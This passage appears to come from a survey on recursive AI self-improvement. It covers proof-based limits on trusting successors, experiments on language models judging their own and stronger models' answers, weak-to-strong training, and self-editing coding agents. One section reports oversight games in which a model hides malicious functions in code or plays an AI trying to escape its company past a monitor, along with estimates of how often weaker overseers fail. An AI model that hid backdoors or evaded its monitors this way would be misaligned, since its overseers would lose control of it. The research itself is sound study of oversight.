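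Limiting the length of the successor's proofs also helps, just as a time limit helps with tests. If the limit is a thousand symbols, the parent can prove, for any given statement, that if the successor finds a proof that short, the statement is true. If such a proof exists, the parent can find it and prove the statement directly. If none exists, the parent can establish this by checking every string of up to a thousand symbols. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings, too many for anyone to check, but logicians know quicker methods for some statements of this kind.

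Replacing proof with probability has been less successful. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements instead of proving them, but it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. An expert who reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, thought it was hard to predict how far these methods could go in practice. MIRI agreed, and reported that a project to build such reasoning into HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, had been "slow going".

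Builders can also avoid the question by not letting the system rewrite its verifier. Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving system needs unchanging parts, such as its goals or its verification module. A fixed verifier imposes the high but fixed ceiling that Lu's result implies.

### Alexander's measure of intelligence

The Löbian obstacle concerns what a parent can prove about its successor. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the mathematician Samuel Alexander (2019) reaches a stronger conclusion, that under certain conditions the successor must be less intelligent than its parent. His measure of intelligence uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2 and eventually ω². The ordinals go up forever, but any descending sequence of them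 is finite. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number, and if that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain.

Alexander represents ordinals with computer programs. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a program counts as an ordinal notation if everything it prints is an ordinal notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. The ordinals that programs can represent in this way are the computable ordinals.

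He then imagines an agent alone in an empty room, with all eternity to list the mathematical facts it knows. The agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and everything it knows is true. He defines its intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose notation it recognises as an ordinal notation. An agent that recognises notations for every finite number but nothing larger has intelligence ω. To exceed ω, it has to notice the pattern in these notations and write a program that captures it, which Alexander argues takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise.

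### Why the parent outranks the child

Suppose an agent X creates an agent Y, knowing both Y's code and that Y is truthful. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) gives a plain version of the proof that X must then be more intelligent than Y:

1. If someone told Y to list ordinal notations forever, it would produce some list L.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints exactly L.
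3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything on L is an ordinal notation.
4. P therefore prints only ordinal notations, so X knows that P is one too.
5. P stands for an ordinal greater than every ordinal on the list, which is exactly Y's intelligence. Since X knows P, X's intelligence is greater still.

For example, if Y knows notations only for the finite numbers, then P stands for ω, and X's intelligence is at least ω + 1. X doesn't need to run Y or P, which might take too long. It only needs to paste Y's code into another program and reason about the resulting program. Choosing Y at random from several designs doesn't help either, because if X knows that Y will be truthful whichever design is chosen, X is more intelligent than all of them.

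If each agent in a line creates the next under these conditions, intelligence decreases at every step, so the line must end. The tower of proof systems has the same limit, even with added levels numbered ω and above. But an agent of intelligence ω² might have more descendants than any number fixed in advance, so the theorem gives no date by which the line must end.

Alexander suggested in 2019 that the result seemed to "disprove, or at least severely limit" the possibility of an intelligence explosion, though he also made the weaker claim that an explosion is not a foregone conclusion. In 2020 he compared the result with the Knight-Darwin law in biology, according to which no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

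A child may outrank its parents if two agents build it together, each writing part of its code and keeping that part secret from the other. Neither parent then knows the whole code, so neither can write the program P. But a single grandparent that created both parents, and could infer the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, would still outrank the child.

The other way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is for the parent not to know that its child is truthful. An agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, which is just as intelligent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent can't know that the copy is truthful. The logician William Reinhardt proved that an idealised agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

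### How much the assumptions matter

Unlimited deduction removes most of what people usually mean by intelligence. If two agents start from the same axioms, and one finds proofs skilfully while the other tries every string of symbols in turn, they get the same score because they would know the same things after unlimited time. Alexander accepts that a child may work faster than its parent and do better in real environments, but he describes such a child as only appearing more practical while the knowledge in the line degenerates. Yet a system that solves in a day what took its parent a century has improved in the sense that matters to the intelligence-explosion argument. If a builder removed one of the parent's axioms about large ordinals and made everything else a thousand times faster, the child would score lower.

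Yampolskiy reports a calculation by Mahoney that has the same weakness. If a program improves itself in isolation, the first version and the number n are enough to describe the nth version, so the nth version's shortest description is only about log₂ n bits longer than the first's, or about 20 bits after a million rounds. By this measure AlphaZero gained almost nothing from playing against itself, although its play improved greatly.

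Isolation also matters to Alexander's theorem, because a child may learn things after its creation, for instance when a trusted mathematics professor tells it about a larger ordinal. Alexander replies that, before comparing the two, someone could tell the parent everything the child had observed, and the parent would then outrank the child again. This is true of the informed parent, but the original parent didn't have that information. The child gained it through experience, as in Ashby's example of the brain.

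The assumption that a creator knows its creation's code is reasonable for software, and developers of neural networks do have all the numbers that define each network. But they don't know that a network is truthful, and current language models are not. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to current language models, or to any line of successors whose makers must learn from experience how reliable each one is.

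The parent must also trust what the child knows about ordinals. Alexander notes that logicians have constructed infinite sequences of theories that might seem to contradict his theorem, but says they work only in weaker languages. Fallenstein's sequence avoids the theorem for a similar reason. Each system trusts the next only about claims that a finite calculation could refute if false, and "this program is an ordinal notation" is not such a claim.

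Alexander says that "mathematical-knowledge-level" may be a better name for his measure. He compares it to a ladder that no agent can climb to the top, whereas an ordinary test stops distinguishing between agents once they all get full marks. This is an advantage, but nobody can mark the test reliably. No program can list all the ordinal notations, and running a candidate, for however long, generally doesn't show whether it is one. An idealised judge without outside help accepts a candidate only if the judge knows it is a notation, and that notation then counts towards the judge's own level.

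So on this one test, the absolute version of the recognition objection is true, and r(x) never exceeds x, because trials don't work and the judge has already drawn every conclusion available to it. Neither condition holds for a real judge of factoring or chess.

### Selection without prior understanding

These results still show a conflict between understanding a successor fully in advance and the successor being greater. If a parent can predict its successor's every action in reasonable time, the successor is no smarter than the parent. A successor also has less mathematical knowledge than its parent if the parent knows its code and knows that it is truthful, at least if both are ideal reasoners and neither learns anything new. The Löbian obstacle limits trust rather than intelligence, and a successor with a slightly weaker proof system can avoid it while being better than its parent at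 almost everything else.

None of this prevents a parent from building a successor that it doesn't understand and comparing the successor's results with its own, without ever proving that the successor's reasoning is sound. Later systems named after the Gödel machine work this way. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, approximates the ideal self-improver with coding agents that edit their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise replaced proofs with tests.

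Without proof, however, some errors are harder to catch. Yampolskiy worries about errors that don't harm a system's performance when they first appear. Trials rarely detect them, so they can build up over generations, like mutations, until the system breaks down or begins to misjudge its own successors.

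## Experiments on how well language models judge work at or above their own level

Language models can both produce answers and judge them, so researchers can measure how reliably a model judges its own answers, those of its equals and those of stronger models. The experimenter has to know the right answers to score the judge, so most of these experiments use mathematics problems, logic puzzles or trivia. Work "above the judge's level" then means a stronger model's answers to questions that people have already settled. These experiments can't directly test a judge on work that nobody knows how to check.

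### Filtering one's own answers

In the simplest kind of self-improvement, a model answers each question many times, judges its own answers, and trains on the ones it accepted. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the judging contributes before any training takes place. They call this the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and a judge g, it is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

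J(f) is the generator's true score, averaged over the questions. û_g is the score the judge gives an answer, and w turns that score into a weight. In most of the experiments, w is 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so f[w(û_g)] is the output that passes the filter. The gap is therefore how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the full set of answers. When a model judges itself, f and g are the same.

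Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. As a judge, it accepts 54 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Of the 78 accepted answers, 69% are right, a gap of 9 percentage points over the original 60%. A model that learns to imitate the accepted answers will be right about 69% of the time. This judge is poor, since it accepts 60% of the wrong answers, but it still helps because it accepts a larger share of the right ones (90%).

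Song and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model answered every question 128 times. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly every method of judging, while larger ones usually gained a few points. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points with each of three methods, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

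A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also divided the gap by the room left for improvement. With some methods of judging, this relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to train the model. Within the range they tested, then, more capable models were not worse judges of themselves, as they would be if the ceiling on judging were low.

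The benefit of filtering depended heavily on the type of task. On trivia questions, the same Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering added less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't tell whether its guess is right either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the Qwen-2 model was right only 9% of the time, but filtering added 17 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing on sudoku, although a short program can check a solution. So a particular judge may be unable to check a task even when checking it is much easier than solving it.

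### Why the gain runs out

When Song and colleagues repeated the process with four Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. Part of the first round's improvement came from two of the models learning to give their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

The gain runs out quickly, which may seem odd. In the example above, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5. If that continued, accuracy would rise from 60% to 69% after one round, 77% after two and about 99% after ten.

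But by the same arithmetic, filtering lowers accuracy on questions where the judge finds a wrong answer more convincing. If the judge accepts the wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 60% of the time, accuracy falls from 60% to 50% after one round and to about 3% after ten. Eventually the generator gives the same answer to each question every time, and further filtering has no effect. Among questions where both answers were available at the start, final accuracy equals the share on which the judge favours the right answer, however often the generator was right initially.

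Song and colleagues found signs of this. After several rounds, a model was more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. Some rare correct answers had apparently disappeared because the judge did not recognise them. The moderate version of the recognition objection predicts this kind of ceiling, set by the judge's consistent mistakes.

### A model's own verdicts compared with true labels

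In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a model does when it uses its own verdicts instead of a perfect judge's. They used puzzles in which the solver has to work out from islanders' statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. A puzzle with two or three islanders has four or eight possible combinations, and one with six to eight islanders has between 64 and 256.

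They trained three of Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. In one method, a model voted repeatedly on whether each of its answers was right, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. In another, it revised rejected answers and learned from the revisions it then accepted. For comparison, other copies of the models trained on labels from the true solutions. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved after one round of training.

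| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Best result with own verdicts | With true labels | Share of the gain achieved with own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 13% |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 72% |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 87% |

The larger models came much closer to what a perfect judge would have achieved. This counts against the idea that a model's verdicts become useless once the answers it judges are as good as its own. But the 12-billion-parameter model could gain only six points even with true labels, so the test left little room for its mistakes as a judge to show.

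The 4-billion-parameter model also improved on puzzles with six to eight people, from 10% accuracy to about 18% after one round, although it had trained only on puzzles with two or three people and had never seen a correct solution. Further rounds, including some on puzzles with four or five people, never raised its accuracy above 21%. When the last of several rounds used true labels instead of the model's own judgements, accuracy reached between 25% and 30%. The model's judging therefore limited its improvement, but it was not the only limit, because the model still failed on at least 70% of these puzzles when the last round used true labels.

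Training on a broader set of problems, which included proofs and scientific questions, produced smaller gains. The same model improved by 1.6 points on one mathematics test and not at all on another. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model's verdicts were less reliable where a flawed argument can look plausible, though they could not separate this from the effect of changing the training problems. They also found that self-training made a single attempt more likely to succeed but hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, which suggests that the models had mostly become more consistent at finding answers they could already find.

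### Repeated self-criticism

A model can also criticise and rewrite an answer without any training. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts sometimes made their answers worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that nearly all new systems base their criticism on an external check, such as running the code. It also describes a study of literary translation by nine models, in which revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original. A judge who could not read the original might mistake the more fluent version for a better translation.

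*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) studied how models revise their own answers over many rounds. Three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each worked on arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. In each of 144 sequences, a model received its previous answer and an instruction to improve it, ten times in a row. Half the sequences also included one external check in the third round, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact.

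Without the check, the models changed their text less and less. DeVilling measured the change by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. This distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. In the sequences with a check, the models changed their text 28% more just after the check than just before it.

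These figures measure change rather than improvement, so they are weaker evidence than they first appear. A model that has found the right answer ought to stop changing it, and almost any new information will cause some rewriting. The stronger evidence is that accuracy on arithmetic and coding stayed the same or fell slightly during unaided self-criticism. DeVilling reports no comparable rise in accuracy after the external check, so the experiment gives more support to the claim that unaided self-criticism stalls than to the claim that one check restores progress.

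### Producing and checking as separate skills

Self-improvement can continue for longer if each successor takes over the judging and better producers are also better judges. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better problem-solvers are better judges in mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another only to say whether its own solutions were right. Both copies then judged solutions written by a different model.

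Training the smallest model to solve problems left its judging accuracy at 46%, while training it to judge raised this to 62%. The middle model's judging accuracy fell from 60% to 55% when it was trained to solve problems and rose to 66% when it was trained to judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model better at judging. Their largest model is an exception on this test, because training it to solve problems raised its judging accuracy from 64% to 69%, almost as much as training it to judge did.

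Learning to judge also made the models better at solving. On six mathematics tests, the copies trained only as judges averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. The copies trained only as solvers averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest model also wrote about a quarter as much text per problem when trained as a judge. Alternating between the two kinds of training produced better results than training on solving alone at every size.

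So r(x), the highest level at which a judge of level x is still reliable, doesn't necessarily rise when a model gets better at producing answers. A developer can raise it by training the judge directly, which may also improve the generator. But Chen and colleagues used known answers to tell the models whether each verdict was correct, so their result doesn't show that the models could have become better judges without an external check.

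### Recognising facts

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation-verification gap. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A computational gap exists when a solution takes more work to find than to check, as in sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating Shakespeare and writing like him. Experimenters can score the first two kinds against right answers, but they have no such standard for the third.

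To study the factual kind, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and taught them to eight open models. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they could also recognise the original facts for longer than they could recall them. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge that accepts both answers can't tell an updated successor from an outdated one.

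They found a similar gap in a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4. It was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If one person proposes the true score and another a false one, and the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the true score 70% of the time and only the false one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. Giving the model more time to reason did not close the gap.

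Song and colleagues had found almost no gain from self-judging on trivia. Besides the difference between the models, the choice of wrong answers probably explains part of the disagreement. Davidson and colleagues created wrong answers by altering the scores, whereas the models in Song and colleagues' study had to reject their own wrong guesses, which they already found plausible. A model may therefore be useful for checking someone else's factual claims even if it is poor at checking its own.

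### How a weaker judge can rank stronger candidates

A judge can rank candidates better than itself if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Suppose it answers a set of yes-or-no questions, is right with probability a, and scores each candidate by how often the candidate agrees with it. If a candidate is right with probability c and the errors are independent, they agree with probability

ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)c.

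This agreement rate rises with c whenever the judge is right more than half the time. A judge that is right 70% of the time will agree with a candidate that is right 80% of the time on 62% of the questions, and with one that is right 90% of the time on 66%. The judge can therefore identify the better of two candidates that are both more accurate than it is. With the same significance level and power as in the chess example, this takes about 2,250 questions per candidate if the candidates answer separate sets.

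The ranking fails if a candidate shares the judge's errors. An exact copy of this judge is right only 70% of the time, but it agrees with the judge on every question and so ranks above both stronger candidates. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the copy's advantage comes from a bias in the score, not from chance.

This is why a judge's average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a candidate answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate, but it misses all ten mistakes, so the accepted answers are no more reliable than before. Another judge is 80% accurate on both right and wrong answers. It accepts 72 of the right answers and two of the wrong ones, so 97% of the answers it accepts are right. The second judge is less accurate but much more useful, because its mistakes are independent of the candidate's.

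In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rated a weaker model above a stronger one. It marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model as correct, and 67% of those from a large Llama model, but on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

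The favouritism extended to models from other developers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy. With that adjustment, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also tended to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency, and also reports that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes.

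Forecasts show that a panel of similar judges may add little to a single judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. For people, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, the average of their forecasts is about as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three forecasters are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and 2.1 at 0.2. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from other questions, and an event that surprises everybody makes all forecasters' errors look alike.

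### Accuracy still counts

Replacing one judge with a model from another developer helps less than these results suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the contribution of shared errors from that of ordinary inaccuracy. If two judges accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

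p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is the effect of correlation. If both judges accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They mainly used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation matters most when close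 to the maximum, as when a model judges its own answers. When one model judges another, choosing a more accurate judge may help more than choosing a less similar one.

They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Both judges are asked about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both judges accept both statements, they share an error. This gives a guaranteed minimum for shared error, but it misses cases where both judges consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. On three of the question sets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two typical models both accepted were false, but the test could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were. It could still be useful on work that no one can mark, because it needs only pairs of statements of which exactly one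 must be true.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance between them. The student did better than its supervisor even though it was trained to copy the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

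Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 12 pairs of smaller open models on 15 language tasks. Before training, the students were right 75.1% of the time. The supervisors had fewer parameters but had already trained on the tasks, and they were right 79.2% of the time. After training on the supervisors' labels, the students reached 82.5%. Students that trained on true labels reached 86.3%, so weak supervision produced a little under half of the improvement over the supervisors that true labels did.

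*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the usual explanation, that the labels draw out knowledge the student already has. Goel and colleagues found that students also learned from their supervisors. Students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that their supervisors got right but that the same models got wrong when trained on true labels. Students also gained more on tasks where their errors were less similar to the supervisor's. After allowing for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, the correlation between similarity of errors and gain was a modest −0.35.

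A theoretical result helps explain why the supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't predict the student's. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study simple linear learners, which can represent only certain patterns. The student inherits errors that fit those patterns and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Even unlimited unlabelled data can't always distinguish such cases, but a limited number of correct labels can. Large language models are not linear learners, so the result illustrates a mechanism without showing how strong it is in practice.

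Weak-to-strong training shows only that a weaker supervisor can help to produce a stronger mind, though it is often taken as direct evidence that a weaker judge can select one. The experimenters knew that the students had improved because they could check them against the true answers. A supervisor that scored candidates by agreement with its own labels would have ranked an exact copy of itself above the improved student. For self-improvement, weak labels may therefore be more useful for training successors than for deciding which to keep.

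### Oversight as the difference in ability grows

A weaker judge has a harder task when the stronger system is trying to fool it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this with four games between an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for different answers. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a malicious function in a program and the overseer looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides what happens.

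Engels and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between pairs of answers on a public website, and separate ratings for playing overseer and opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues estimated that if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure overstates how well oversight works, because a judge who picks between two sides at random will be right half the time.

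These estimates already assume the best possible use of intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. For example, suppose the strongest system's general rating is 500 points above the first overseer's, this gives it a 300-point advantage in the game, and skill in both roles rises point for point with the general rating. A single check then succeeds 15% of the time. With two equal steps, each check succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three, each check succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

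The results support the weaker versions of the recognition objection in cases where candidates actively deceive the judge. They are weaker evidence about ordinary selection, where a candidate may have no interest in misleading the judge. The trend also differed between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more misleading than less capable ones. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often, but mainly because more of their hidden functions worked. The working functions written by more capable models were no harder for the overseers to detect.

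## What self-improving systems have achieved under different kinds of test

Most experiments on judging isolate one step of the self-improvement loop, but several systems now run the whole loop. They usually judge agents by their scores on programming tasks or questions with known answers, which requires no understanding of the agents themselves. Their results show how much the systems can improve with this kind of judging, and whether the judging is what limits their improvement.

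### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent consists of a language model and a program that instructs the model and gives it tools, and only the program changes. The first agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. Each round has four steps:

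1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
3. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

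Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to Python projects, rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing a file by lines and replacing a single piece of text. They had also added their own selection step, in which an agent attempts a task several times and a model chooses the best attempt.

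Much of the gain carried over to new conditions. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot made only a small gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%.

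Selection also inflated some of the scores. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both. Nearly a third of the measured gain disappeared on the larger test, as one would expect when an agent is selected for having the highest of many noisy scores.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the first agent did all the editing, progress soon tapered off, so the later agents were evidently better editors. When each new agent simply replaced the last, one bad change made further progress harder. The archive avoids this by keeping old versions. It also kept two agents that scored lower than their parents but were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have discarded both and ended that line. A system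 that keeps its old versions can therefore use a much less reliable judge than one that must permanently accept or reject each successor.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Sakana AI, where some of the researchers worked, presents this assumption as a finding on its web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The assumption is plausible because editing an agent's code is a coding task, but an agent can do well on the benchmark and still have code that is hard to improve further.

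*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the designers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. The machine therefore scores each agent by the pooled success rate of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. It then has to select which agent produces the next child when some clades have far more results than others.

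It does this by Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options with uncertain success rates. Suppose one clade has succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts and another in 6 of 10. For each clade, the machine draws a success rate at random from a probability distribution based on those results, then expands the clade with the higher draw. If all success rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the second clade gets the higher draw about 70% of the time. The machine still expands the first clade the rest of the time, because the second clade's six successes in ten attempts could be luck.

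The designers also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew every clade's true value could simulate a Gödel machine. No real system knows these values, and the estimates come from the same benchmark tasks as before. Unlike an agent's own score, the estimates take its descendants' performance into account, but they don't measure anything the benchmark leaves out.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks. This score is not directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% because the two systems used different language models. Another listed system scored 78.3% on the same 60 tasks, so the test could measure improvement well above 56.7% and was not what stopped the Huxley-Gödel Machine there.

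### Testing the improver

A series of ever better agents does not prove that the agents are getting better at producing successors. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a fixed update procedure could have produced the whole series. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires testing the improver itself.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, did this with a system that extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can therefore rewrite itself. To measure a meta agent M, they let it produce up to k new task agents, beginning from a task agent A, and calculate

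improvement@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A.

They choose the best agent by its score on separate validation tasks where these exist, and they don't let M change during the measurement.

The meta agents, the parts of the system that make improvements, had evolved on two tasks: predicting whether conferences accepted research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They were then tested on a third, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With a limit of 50 new agents, the median improvement over five runs was 0 for the original meta agent and 0.63 for the evolved ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, since transferring it alone gave 0.62, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.10.

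The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its grades in the required format, so some of the gain to 0.63 came from fixing the format. When Zhang and colleagues instead started from a hand-built grader that already worked, the system raised accuracy on held-out problems from 67% to 70%. In a longer comparison of 200 rounds, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are good evidence that an improver can itself improve and carry its skill to a new subject, but they aren't evidence of acceleration, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim any.

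In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with MetaRSI, a system that can change its training data, the program around its language model and the model's weights. They gave the same improved version to two improvers with equal budgets. The original improver raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.9 points, and an improver that MetaRSI had revised raised it by 7.2.

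The gains shrank from 10.9 points in the first round to 1.4 in the fifth, even with a revised improver in every round. The average score had risen from about 40% to about 66%, so about a third of the marks were still available. An agent that solved more tasks would have scored higher, and the judge would have detected the improvement. The slowdown therefore seems to reflect a failure to produce improvements rather than a failure to recognise them. Tan and colleagues attribute it to the limits of a fairly small language model learning without outside teaching.

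### AlphaEvolve and the infrastructure of AI

These systems improve themselves directly, while Google's AlphaEvolve improves the software and hardware used to develop AI. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, call it the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each version through an automatic evaluator, and builds on the versions that do well. Its results included better ways of scheduling jobs in data centres, simpler circuits for AI chips, and faster routines for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the work in training a neural network. Google used these in its own AI infrastructure, and engineers have since applied the same method to other production software.

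The judge in such a case only has to check that a routine gives correct answers and measure how long it takes, without assessing a mind. Unlike an exam, a timing test has no maximum score, so it can keep ranking candidates as long as they keep getting faster. Such a judge would work equally well on routines from a system far more intelligent than its designers.

However, the feedback can be weak. A routine that cuts the cost of training by 1% lets a developer train 1% more for the same money, and no routine can get faster forever. In addition, AlphaEvolve works on problems that already come with an evaluator. Its results show that a simple measurement can select designs that help build the next AI system, but not that such measurements exist for most of what makes one system more intelligent than another.

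### Does stronger checking go with stronger self-improvement?

Chen and colleagues put the checks that these systems use in order of reliability:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, which never accept an invalid proof.
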